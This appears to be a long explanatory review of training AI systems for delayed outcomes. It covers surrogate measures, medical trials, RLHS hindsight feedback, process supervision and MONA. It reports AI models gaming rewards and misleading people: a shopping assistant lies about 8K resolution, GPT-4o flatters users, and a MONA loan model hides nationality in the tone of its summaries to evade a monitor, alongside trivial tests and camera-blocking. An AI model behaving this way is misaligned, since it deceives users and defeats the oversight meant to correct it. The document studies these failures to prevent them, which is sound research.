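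The 3.7% figure somewhat understates how well the models did, because it leaves out protection they set up in the first two days. GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5% of its customers' product lines by Day 14. Protecting customers early is sensible, but it doesn't show that a model can learn from a delayed effect. After Day 14, none of the nine models clearly increased protection more when customers were reacting than in normal quarters.

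Bansal and colleagues used replay to test whether the models' written diagnoses were correct. They found 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had run short of a product and noted that it should stock more, but the models raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed these cases with the orders that the notes called for, the business's value at the end of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. The models had often identified a profitable change and failed to make it.

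### Training from replayed mornings

In their first attempt at training, the researchers avoided the long chain of decisions by scoring each one separately. They scored each morning's onion order by comparing it with the fixed rule's order. Training raised these daily scores, but profit over the full 90 days fell.

The daily score ignored how one order affects others. Products on the same truck count towards a shared minimum for delivery fees, today's unsold stock loses value on later days, and every purchase draws on the same cash. The score rewarded large orders of a single item, and in early prototypes up to 306 cases were refused at the storage dock in a quarter. This is a form of reward hacking, and it shows the danger of using an early measurement in place of a late outcome.

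Copying stronger models didn't work either. Bansal and colleagues trained an open model on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs. In 24 tests, the copy stopped early 17 times because of errors and never made more profit than the run it was continuing. They suggest it failed because it learned from public records, which leave out the private reasoning the stronger models used to keep track of their actions.

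They had more success with replay, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The training program picked a morning between Day 60 and Day 85 of a stored run by a stronger model, restored the business to that state and had Qwen finish the quarter four times. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 if it didn't. If only one of the four beat the original run, it got a training weight of +3 and the others got −1 each. If all four beat it or none did, the model learned nothing from that morning.

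Every decision after the restart still gets the same credit or blame, so replay doesn't isolate a single cause. But it shortens the chain from 90 mornings to between five and 30, and Kim and colleagues found that shorter chains make training more stable.

Rewarding profit worked worse than rewarding a win, because the simulator scored a crashed run as a loss of about $65,000. If one of four continuations crashes and the other three each lose $20,000, the baseline for each survivor is the average of the other runs, −$35,000. All three survivors then look $15,000 better than their baseline and are strongly reinforced, even if the original run did much better. Over four updates, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% with the profit reward, compared with 94% with the win reward.

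Bansal and colleagues tested the model before and after training on a sixth business that they had kept out of development:

| Result over 12 quarters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times the model turned off protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Quarters with every customer protected from the first day | 10 | 12 |
| Share of checks where the model recognised the effects of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |
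| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The model kept its commitments much more consistently but was hardly better at recognising the problem. Both versions also had written instructions to protect every customer from the first day, a rule the researchers had worked out from the records of other businesses. Training made the model better at following a known rule, but it didn't teach it to discover that short deliveries drive customers away.

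The effect on profit is uncertain. Average profit improved by $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The trained model protected its customers but hadn't learned to order early enough to do so cheaply. It spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending came after it had passed up cheaper wholesale offers that it could have bought on credit.

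### Work that nobody can rewind

Replaying a decision requires a simulator or an environment that developers can reset. For example, they can restore a software project to yesterday's version and let a model try a different fix. But a hospital can't undo a patient's treatment to try another drug, and a company can't repeat a product launch with the same customers.

A simulator can be only as accurate as its designers' knowledge of the causes. Bansal and colleagues wrote the rule that links short deliveries to lost orders, and they rejected other possible delayed effects that did too little damage in most stores. In a real business, nobody knows in advance whether such a link exists or how strong it is. A model trained in the simulator will learn the designers' assumptions even if they are wrong.

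Sometimes a model can find a cause without rewinding the run. In one SMB Bench run, Gemini 4 Argon protected two of its six customers on Day 2. By Day 10, the other four had received short deliveries and cut their orders by 40% to 50%, while the protected two were ordering as much as before. The model compared the groups and protected all six that morning. This was a small controlled trial, but the model hadn't chosen the two customers at random, and the business lost orders from the other four before the cause became clear.

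## When can an early measurement stand in for the final outcome?

Businesses and school years produce early signs of how they will turn out. A company that offers an AI tutor won't know until the summer which students pass their exams, but it can give them a quiz after each lesson. If quiz results predict exam results well enough, the company can reward the tutor when students pass quizzes instead of waiting for the exams.

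A *surrogate* is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome. The daily score for onion orders in SMB Bench failed as a surrogate for quarterly profit because training raised the score while profit fell.

### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. Students with tidy handwriting might do better in chemistry exams, but handwriting lessons wouldn't teach them chemistry. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion for medical trials, which requires that once doctors know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received doesn't help them predict the outcome. For the tutor, students with the same quiz result must have the same chance of passing the exam whether the new tutor or the old one taught them. Statisticians write the criterion as W ⊥ Y | S, which means that the treatment W and the outcome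 Y are independent among cases with the same value of the surrogate S.

A treatment breaks this condition if it affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of smaller classes, which may raise pupils' later earnings through skills that test scores don't capture. A treatment can also raise the surrogate without changing what the surrogate normally reflects. People who click on an informative advertisement are usually interested in the product, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who will never buy it. Also measuring how long visitors stay on the website would reduce this error, though it might not remove it.

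A developer can't check Prentice's criterion when a surrogate would be most useful, because the check requires late outcomes from people who received the new treatment, and the surrogate is meant to replace those outcomes.

### Learning the link from old cases

Athey and colleagues combine several early measurements into one prediction, which they call a *surrogate index*. The method has four steps:

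1. Take old cases with known late outcomes, and estimate the average outcome for each combination of early measurements and background characteristics.
2. Try the new policy in a randomised experiment that lasts long enough to collect the same early measurements.
3. Use the estimates from the old cases to predict a late outcome for each person in the experiment.
4. Subtract the average prediction for people under the old policy from the average for people under the new one.

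The answer is correct under three assumptions. First, the two groups in the experiment must not differ systematically at the start, which random assignment takes care of. Second, Prentice's criterion must hold. Third, the link between early measurements and late outcomes must be the same in the experiment as in the old cases, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*.

Suppose 80% of students who pass the quiz later pass the exam, compared with 40% of those who fail it. Under the old tutor, half the students pass the quiz, so 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% pass the exam. Under a new tutor, 90% pass the quiz, so the index predicts that 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% will pass the exam.

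Now suppose the tutor produced some of the added quiz passes by drilling students on likely quiz questions without teaching them the subject. These students still have only a 40% chance of passing the exam.

| Situation | Genuine quiz passes | Hollow quiz passes | Predicted exam passes | Actual exam passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tutor | 50% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| New tutor, no added passes hollow | 90% | 0% | 76% | 76% |
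| New tutor, half of added passes hollow | 70% | 20% | 76% | 68% |
| New tutor, all added passes hollow | 50% | 40% | 76% | 60% |

The index predicts 76% in all three situations with the new tutor because it uses only the quiz results. The failure would show up in the exam results of students who passed the quiz. If half of the added passes were hollow, 71% of those students would pass the exam instead of 80%.

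Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a job programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside county, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points. The effect was large at first and then faded, so assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last gives an estimate of 11.7 points. An index based on the same six quarters, with their link to the long-term outcome learned from 13,725 people at three other sites, gave 6.1 points.

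With one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points. Even among people with the same employment record over three quarters, long-term employment differed between those in the programme and those outside it, which violates Prentice's criterion. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had nine years of results. They propose building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers evaluating the next job programme could choose one in advance.

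Old data can mislead even if the treatment works entirely through the surrogate. Motivated students tend to pass both quizzes and exams, so part of the gap between 80% and 40% may come from motivation, which a new tutor might not change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how a hidden cause like this can make an index overestimate long-term effects. In the worst case, a change to an online service raises short-term engagement but lowers the number of users who stay, a reversal that statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the index for cases where researchers can't observe the hidden cause.

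### Why training finds hollow markers

In the old data, most students who passed a quiz had learned the subject, since nobody was training a tutor to get them through quizzes. Rewarding the tutor for quiz passes changes this. Suppose explaining a topic properly gets 70% of students through the quiz, while drilling them on likely questions gets 95% through. Each round of training will then make drilling more common, even if the tutor has no intention to cheat.

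Selection has a similar effect even without drilling. If a developer compares 1,000 versions of a tutor and keeps the one with the best quiz results, those results will tend to overstate how much its students learned. The more versions the developer compares, the larger this error is likely to be.

A surrogate can therefore work well for evaluating a change made for other reasons, but fail as a training target. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. One of them described how a company might notice that users who are active after seven days are often still active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification on day seven, more people will be active that day, but their activity may no longer predict whether they are active on day 60.

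### Heart drugs and cancer drugs

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave these patients drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with three drugs. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so the early measurement had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison.

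The researchers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. Non-fatal heart problems were about equally common in both groups, so tracking those would not have revealed the harm. Unlike the tutoring example, where the worst result was no improvement, CAST shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate and still make the outcome much worse.

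Medicine still uses surrogates because patients also die while waiting for new treatments. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases based on early measurements, such as whether a tumour shrinks on a scan. The manufacturer must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. By late 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and no survival benefit for 30, while the effect of the other 33 was still unknown. About 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received one of these treatments early, but only 45.3% of them for a use that later showed a survival benefit.

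Early access saved an estimated 76,000 years of life in total, but three approvals account for 68% of that figure. Relying on surrogates let through a few very good drugs along with many that did little or nothing for survival. Some of the 33 unknown cases may turn out well, and a drug can improve patients' lives without extending them. However, Naci and colleagues cite evidence that for more than half of accelerated approvals, the trials meant to confirm the benefit also relied on surrogates. Such a trial can confirm that a drug shrinks tumours, but not that it helps patients live longer.

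How well a surrogate works also depends on the drug and the disease. In *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)*, Rahimzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 194 randomised trials that reported both survival and the time until the cancer grew or returned.

| Trials | Reduction in risk of growth or return | Reduction in risk of death |
|---|---|---|
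| All 194 | 45% | 24% |
| Ovarian cancer | 45% | 13% |
| Head and neck cancer | 30% | 28% |
| Targeted drugs | 52% | 26% |
| Immune checkpoint inhibitors | 28% | 29% |

In trials, immune checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours, reduced the risk of tumour growth and the risk of death by about the same amount. Someone who learned the link from those trials would expect a targeted drug that halves the risk of growth to halve the risk of death too, but the actual reduction in the risk of death is about half that size. Part of the gap may arise because patients in the comparison group often receive the new drug once their cancer grows, which makes the difference in survival smaller.

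### More cancers found, or fewer cancers missed?

In cancer screening, the early measurement is usually the number of cancers detected. A screening programme can raise this number by finding dangerous tumours sooner, but also by overdiagnosing harmless ones. The Swedish MASAI trial, which tested AI support for reading mammograms, shows how long it can take to tell the two apart.

The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only the mammograms that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

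The detection counts came first. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 5.0 per 1,000 screened without it, although radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings. But the AI group also had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and the other group had 45. Some in situ cancers, especially low-grade ones, never become dangerous. An interim report, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, had already raised the possibility of overdiagnosis. The later counts were somewhat reassuring, because about half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade and the number of lowest-grade ones did not increase.

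The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous tumours that they would otherwise miss, fewer women should develop symptoms before their next screening. Finding a harmless tumour doesn't reduce this number, since the tumour would never have caused symptoms.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Lund University, which ran the trial, describes this as 12% fewer, or 82 cases compared with 93. But the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with between 35% fewer and 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would be acceptable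 if it caused at most 20% more interval cancers. The trial met that goal, but it didn't show that AI support prevents interval cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI support. This is less conclusive than it sounds because sensitivity also counts harmless cancers found at screening. Screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/431, or 78.4%.

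Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra detections may have been slow-growing tumours that the next screening would have caught. If so, future screenings should find fewer cancers in the AI group. Overdiagnosis would not cause that drop. Interval cancers are also only a surrogate for deaths, and Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial supports using AI to save radiologists' time, but it hasn't yet shown that the extra detections help women live longer.

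### When user ratings misled training

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic. It praised bad ideas, agreed with people's doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A thumbs-up is a surrogate for whether an answer helped, but users normally give it before they have acted on the answer. Flattery can therefore earn a thumbs-up even if the advice turns out badly a month later. RLHS, a training method, aims to fix this by showing raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it.

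Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and had no specific test for sycophancy. The user trial wasn't an independent check on the ratings, because it also measured short-term reactions. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test of each, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up reward.

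Online platforms' broader experience with long-term effects is less alarming than this episode suggests. The specialists Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time. But in one analysis the predictions identified only 79% of the changes that proved worth launching, and in another only 65%. High agreement is easier to reach when many changes have no clear effect.

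The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, and watch time fell by 0.5% over three weeks, then rose above the comparison group's level within three months. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that changes to chatbots may have a similar problem. If so, a developer who judged a chatbot on a week of engagement could be misled, as Facebook would have been by its results after a month.

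### Rewarding a model for predicted long-term value

A developer can try to avoid this by training on a prediction of the late outcome instead of on the early measurement. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found some support for this method in decisions about which customers to target. Estimates from a surrogate index soon matched the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. By contrast, choosing customers to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not clearly beat the company's existing approach.

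*DMRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used such a prediction as the reward for a language model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The model edits a document of instructions for adjusting the company's advertising system. A second model with fixed parameters follows the instructions, and the company tests the new settings on real users. A separate predictor uses the first day's results to estimate the value of each edit over seven days. The researchers had trained the predictor on about 12 million records from earlier experiments and kept it fixed while the language model learned.

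In the main live test, the time people spent in the app fell by 0.020% on the first day but rose by 0.082% over seven days, and the company's overall measure of value rose by 0.052%. These effects are small, though the researchers regard anything above 0.01% as useful on a platform of that size. When they trained the predictor and the language model at the same time, the overall measure fell by 0.039%, possibly because the predictor relied too heavily on first-day results.

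The result depended on the training method as well as the predictor. With the same predictor but a different training method, SAGE, the company's measure of advertising value rose by 0.757% on the first day and then fell by 0.911% over the week. The full system's gain varied from 0.021% to 0.064% across tests run in different periods. A week is short compared with the months or years that many outcomes take. The measure also includes the company's revenue and people's time in the app, so a gain doesn't show that users were better off.

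### Tests before and during training

Before training on a surrogate, a developer should check it against past experiments as well as past cases. In past cases, students who pass quizzes may also pass exams because they are motivated, but an experiment that assigns students randomly makes motivation about equal between groups. For each experiment, the developer can compare the tested change's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the final outcome. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026) describes a similar comparison that Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses for drugs. The institute treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the correlation between the two effects is at least 0.85 even at the low end of the margin of error, and as invalid if it is no more than 0.70 even at the high end.

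This comparison can mislead when effects are small. If one group has, by chance, more enthusiastic users, its early and late results will both look good, and the surrogate will seem to work even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest splitting each experiment's users at random, then measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. They also warn that a surrogate usually works only for experiments like those it was tested on. The relationship between surrogate and outcome found for changes to notifications may not hold for changes to rankings, and one found in lightly trained models may not hold for a model strongly optimized to raise the surrogate.

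If at least one past experiment ran to the end, the developer can test Prentice's criterion as Athey and colleagues did, by checking whether treated and untreated people with the same early results had different outcomes. The developer can also test the early measurement by deliberately trying to game it. If a tutor that only drills students on likely questions does well on the quiz, the company should change the quiz before using it as a reward.

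During training, the company should keep a random group of students with the old tutor and follow some students in both groups through to the exam. In the earlier example, the index predicts that about 80 of every 100 students who pass the quiz will pass the exam, and chance alone would rarely bring this below 72. If half of the added quiz passes don't reflect real learning, the expected number falls to 71. The company would then detect the problem about half the time by following 100 quiz-passers, and almost always by following 400.

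The exam results will reflect the tutor as it was months earlier, so the company also needs faster checks on the current version. It could give students extra questions that never count towards the tutor's reward and see whether scores on them rise along with the quiz results. If only the quiz results rise, the tutor is probably helping students pass the quizzes without teaching them the material, and the company can stop training before the exams.

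The final check also has to include outcomes that nobody expects to get worse. CAST's researchers expected the drugs to save lives, but they kept a placebo group and counted deaths from every cause, which showed that the drugs were killing people.

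## Should evaluators judge simulated consequences or approve each step?

People who rate a chatbot's advice before acting on it are forecasting how the advice will turn out. ChatGPT's users gave ratings like this, which OpenAI partly blamed for GPT-4o's sycophancy. Raters often have little to go on except the advice itself, so a model can get higher ratings by making them expect better results.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same problem in everyday use. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions, for instance by sending romantic messages that Claude scripted. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe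 potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who sent Claude's messages regretted it afterwards. We can't tell from the ratings how many did, and some people may really prefer to be told what to do. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that business incentives make the problem worse, because companies measure engagement but seldom what happens to users later.

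Developers can show raters a simulated result before they rate, or keep relying on raters' predictions but stop the model from learning long plans that exploit those predictions. Neither approach requires waiting for the real outcome, so both are attractive for work that resolves late or never.

### Rating after a simulated result

Ratings that people give before they see what the work led to are *foresight feedback*, and ratings they give afterwards are *hindsight feedback*. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, train models on hindsight feedback about results that a language model has made up. In their main setting, an online shop, it works like this:

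1. A customer who wants, say, a television with 8K resolution asks the assistant about three products.
2. The customer picks one of the three or leaves without buying.
3. A separate language model, the *world model*, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer learns this result and compares the service with that of another conversation.
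5. Training makes the assistant more likely to behave as it did in the preferred conversation.

During training, a language model with 70 billion parameters acted as both the customer and the world model, and it supplied 10,000 comparisons for each setting. The assistants had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Liang and colleagues also measured how well each customer really did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable product scores up to 1, depending on its price relative to the cheapest suitable one. When the 7-billion-parameter assistant was trained on immediate ratings, its average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score fell to −0.71, much worse than if they had bought nothing. The assistant had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With hindsight ratings,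 the average satisfaction rating was only 0.41, but the true score rose to 0.18.

### Why an inaccurate simulator can still help

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. If the assistant lies, the customer buys a television, and if it tells the truth, the customer leaves. A satisfied customer scores +1, a disappointed one −1 and one who leaves 0. If the evaluator scores the lie before the result is known, it gets +1. If the evaluator scores a simulated result instead, and the world model gets the television's resolution wrong 20% of the time, the lie scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 on average, which is still less than the 0 for telling the truth.

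The lie fails because the assistant's words don't affect the world model's mistakes. Liang and colleagues propose keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that its simulation depends only on the product and the customer's actions. If the prompt included the conversation and the world model simulated the outcome as though the lie were true, the lie would earn +1 again.

Keeping the two apart isn't enough, however. In the example, lying would be the better strategy if the world model were wrong more than half the time. The assistant can also still influence what the customer buys, so if the world model consistently overrates one brand, the assistant will learn to steer customers towards it, even though it can't argue with the world model directly.

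To test a weaker simulator, Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the 7-billion-parameter model they were training as the assistant. The true score fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

Stopping a simulation early also introduces error. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from stopping after N steps is at most γᴺ⁺¹ × R/(1 − γ), where R is the range of possible rewards at each step and γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose importance. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, a rater who sees ten steps could misjudge the difference between two answers by up to 3.1 points. After 50 steps, the limit is 0.05. The formula doesn't account for mistakes within the simulation, and a longer simulation gives the world model more chances to make them.

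### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each a shopping task with a fixed requirement. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings (RLHF) and half used one trained with hindsight (RLHS). Everyone decided whether to buy, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

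| Measure | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two assistants nearly the same first rating. A developer who collected only that rating would have had no reason to prefer the assistant whose users were far less likely to want to return their purchase.

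The task was unusually favourable to the method, though. The shop kept a table of every product's features, so "simulating" a purchase meant little more than looking them up. A simulator of a career change or a course of treatment would have to predict things nobody has written down. The shoppers also weren't spending their own money, and the test revealed the same kind of fact used in training. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple query to a world model may not capture a longer chain of causes.

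There is some evidence that the benefit of hindsight training extends beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the model trained with hindsight on the shopping task averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before that training and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

Later work extends simulation to less clear-cut consequences. In *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists events that could follow from a piece of advice, then events that could follow from those, each with a likelihood, a severity and a time frame of days, months or years. The model then describes how the groups most affected might react, and the assistant rewrites its advice. This improved results by over 20% on 100 prompts that look harmless but could lead to indirect harm. However, the model reads the advice before predicting events, so training could favour advice that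 merely makes the predictions sound better. The prompts were also synthetic, and nobody followed the advice to see what happened.

Two papers from autumn 2026 illustrate the gap between simulated people and real ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained a recommendation model on simulated users' reactions. The model earned the highest total reward of those compared over ten rounds, but the same simulator awarded it. *MIMESIS* (2026) tested an assistant on nine simulated users but didn't test whether the gains carry over to people. It warns that simulators from different companies may share biases. Using several simulators may therefore offer less protection than it seems to, just as hiring more raters doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

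### Marking the working as well as the answer

A developer can reward the steps of a task instead of simulating how it ends. This is called *process supervision*, and it began with mathematics, where a teacher can mark a line of working before the solution is finished.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on school arithmetic problems. Rewarding only the final answer gave almost as many right answers as teaching the model with worked solutions, with error rates of 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with right answers, 12.4% of those from the best model trained directly on final answers had at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained on judgements of steps. The figures for wrong steps are rough, because the raters often disagreed about which steps were wrong.

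A *process reward model* learns from people's marks to score each step automatically. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected 800,000 marks on steps in solutions to harder mathematics problems to train one. They focused on wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly, since marking obvious mistakes would have done little to improve it. A solution's score is the estimated probability that every step is right, so ten steps at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

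When the reward model picked the best of many attempts at each problem, 78.2% of its choices were right. On exams newer than the training data, 72.9% were right, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. However, Lightman and colleagues used the reward model's scores only to choose between finished solutions. Like other surrogates, a score that works for choosing can fail as a training target.

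In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a model to raise its total step score, and the score rose while the share of right answers stayed flat. The step scores were also much less accurate on harder problems, where developers need more help judging the work, and many correct solutions got low scores.

Their solution is to use step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails, which leaves the model nothing to learn from the automatic check. This happened on about 80% of problems in one difficult set. Whenever some attempts succeed and others fail, the reward depends only on the check. The method raised average accuracy on six sets of problems by about 20% for a small model and 12% for a larger one. It needs an automatic check for most of the training, so it can't be used unchanged on work whose outcome never arrives.

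### Approving each step for where it leads

Ordinary process supervision still lets later rewards influence earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that a model can therefore learn to take steps that look good but also set up a high reward later, including by misleading whoever gives that reward. They call this *multi-step reward hacking*, since no single step is enough to carry it out.

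MONA is short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An overseer looks at a step, judges how useful it will be for the rest of the task, and gives a reward immediately. Training then treats each step as if the task ended there. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for the immediate rewards at each step, and A₁ for the overseer's approval of the first step. The two methods then train the first step to maximise different things:

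| Method | What the first step learns to maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … |
| MONA | r₁ + A₁ |

Suppose a model writes tests for a computer program and then writes the program, which earns a higher reward the more tests it passes. An overseer checks that the tests are correct but can't tell whether they are thorough, so easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9. The program later earns 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training with no discounting adds the two rewards, giving 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step using only the overseer's score, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by writing easy tests, even though the overseer can't tell them from thorough ones.

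Evaluators must base their approval on what they predict a step will lead to, not on what it led to. Methods that score a step after seeing the final outcome, such as Chakrabarti and Indurthi's, would reintroduce the later reward into the step's score.

### Three ways to cheat

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks designed to reward cheating. The first was the programming task, with 649 training problems. Across ten training runs, ordinary training led the model to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. Training with MONA produced better programs, although the measured reward was lower. The model started with instructions to be a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to make a visible difference.

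The second task was to approve or reject loans without using the applicant's nationality. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The model then decided from its summary alone, earning +1 if it matched the recorded decision and −1 if it didn't. The researchers had made up the records so that nationality always predicted the decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

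With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and received almost no penalties from the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, then approved or rejected each application based on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the model's score dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

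In the third task, a simple program had to push one of two boxes into a hole on a 4 × 4 grid. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, so a program that blocked the camera could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the original runs, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath took these numbers from data the MONA team had released, so they confirm the published result but don't replicate it independently.

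MONA's near-perfect score also depended on near-perfect oversight, because the approvals came from a program that already had the right strategy. Heath replaced it with an overseer trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. In the best run, the agent being trained never cheated, but it did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time. That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely finishes the task has few opportunities to cheat, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a learned overseer would be safe.

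### What MONA gives up

In the loan task, training with MONA reduced reward by as much as 0.6 points, which the developers were glad to lose, but they won't always welcome such a loss. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Training with MONA steers a model away from good strategies that people can't recognise as good, as well as bad ones they can't recognise as bad.

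A model trained with MONA can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval scores accurately reflect how well an expert would do after each possible step, a perfectly trained MONA model does at least as well as the expert, because it can pick the best-rated step every time, including steps the expert would have missed. If the scores accurately reflect how well an ideal player would do, the model plays ideally. Real overseers are less accurate, and how much their mistakes matter depends on the task.

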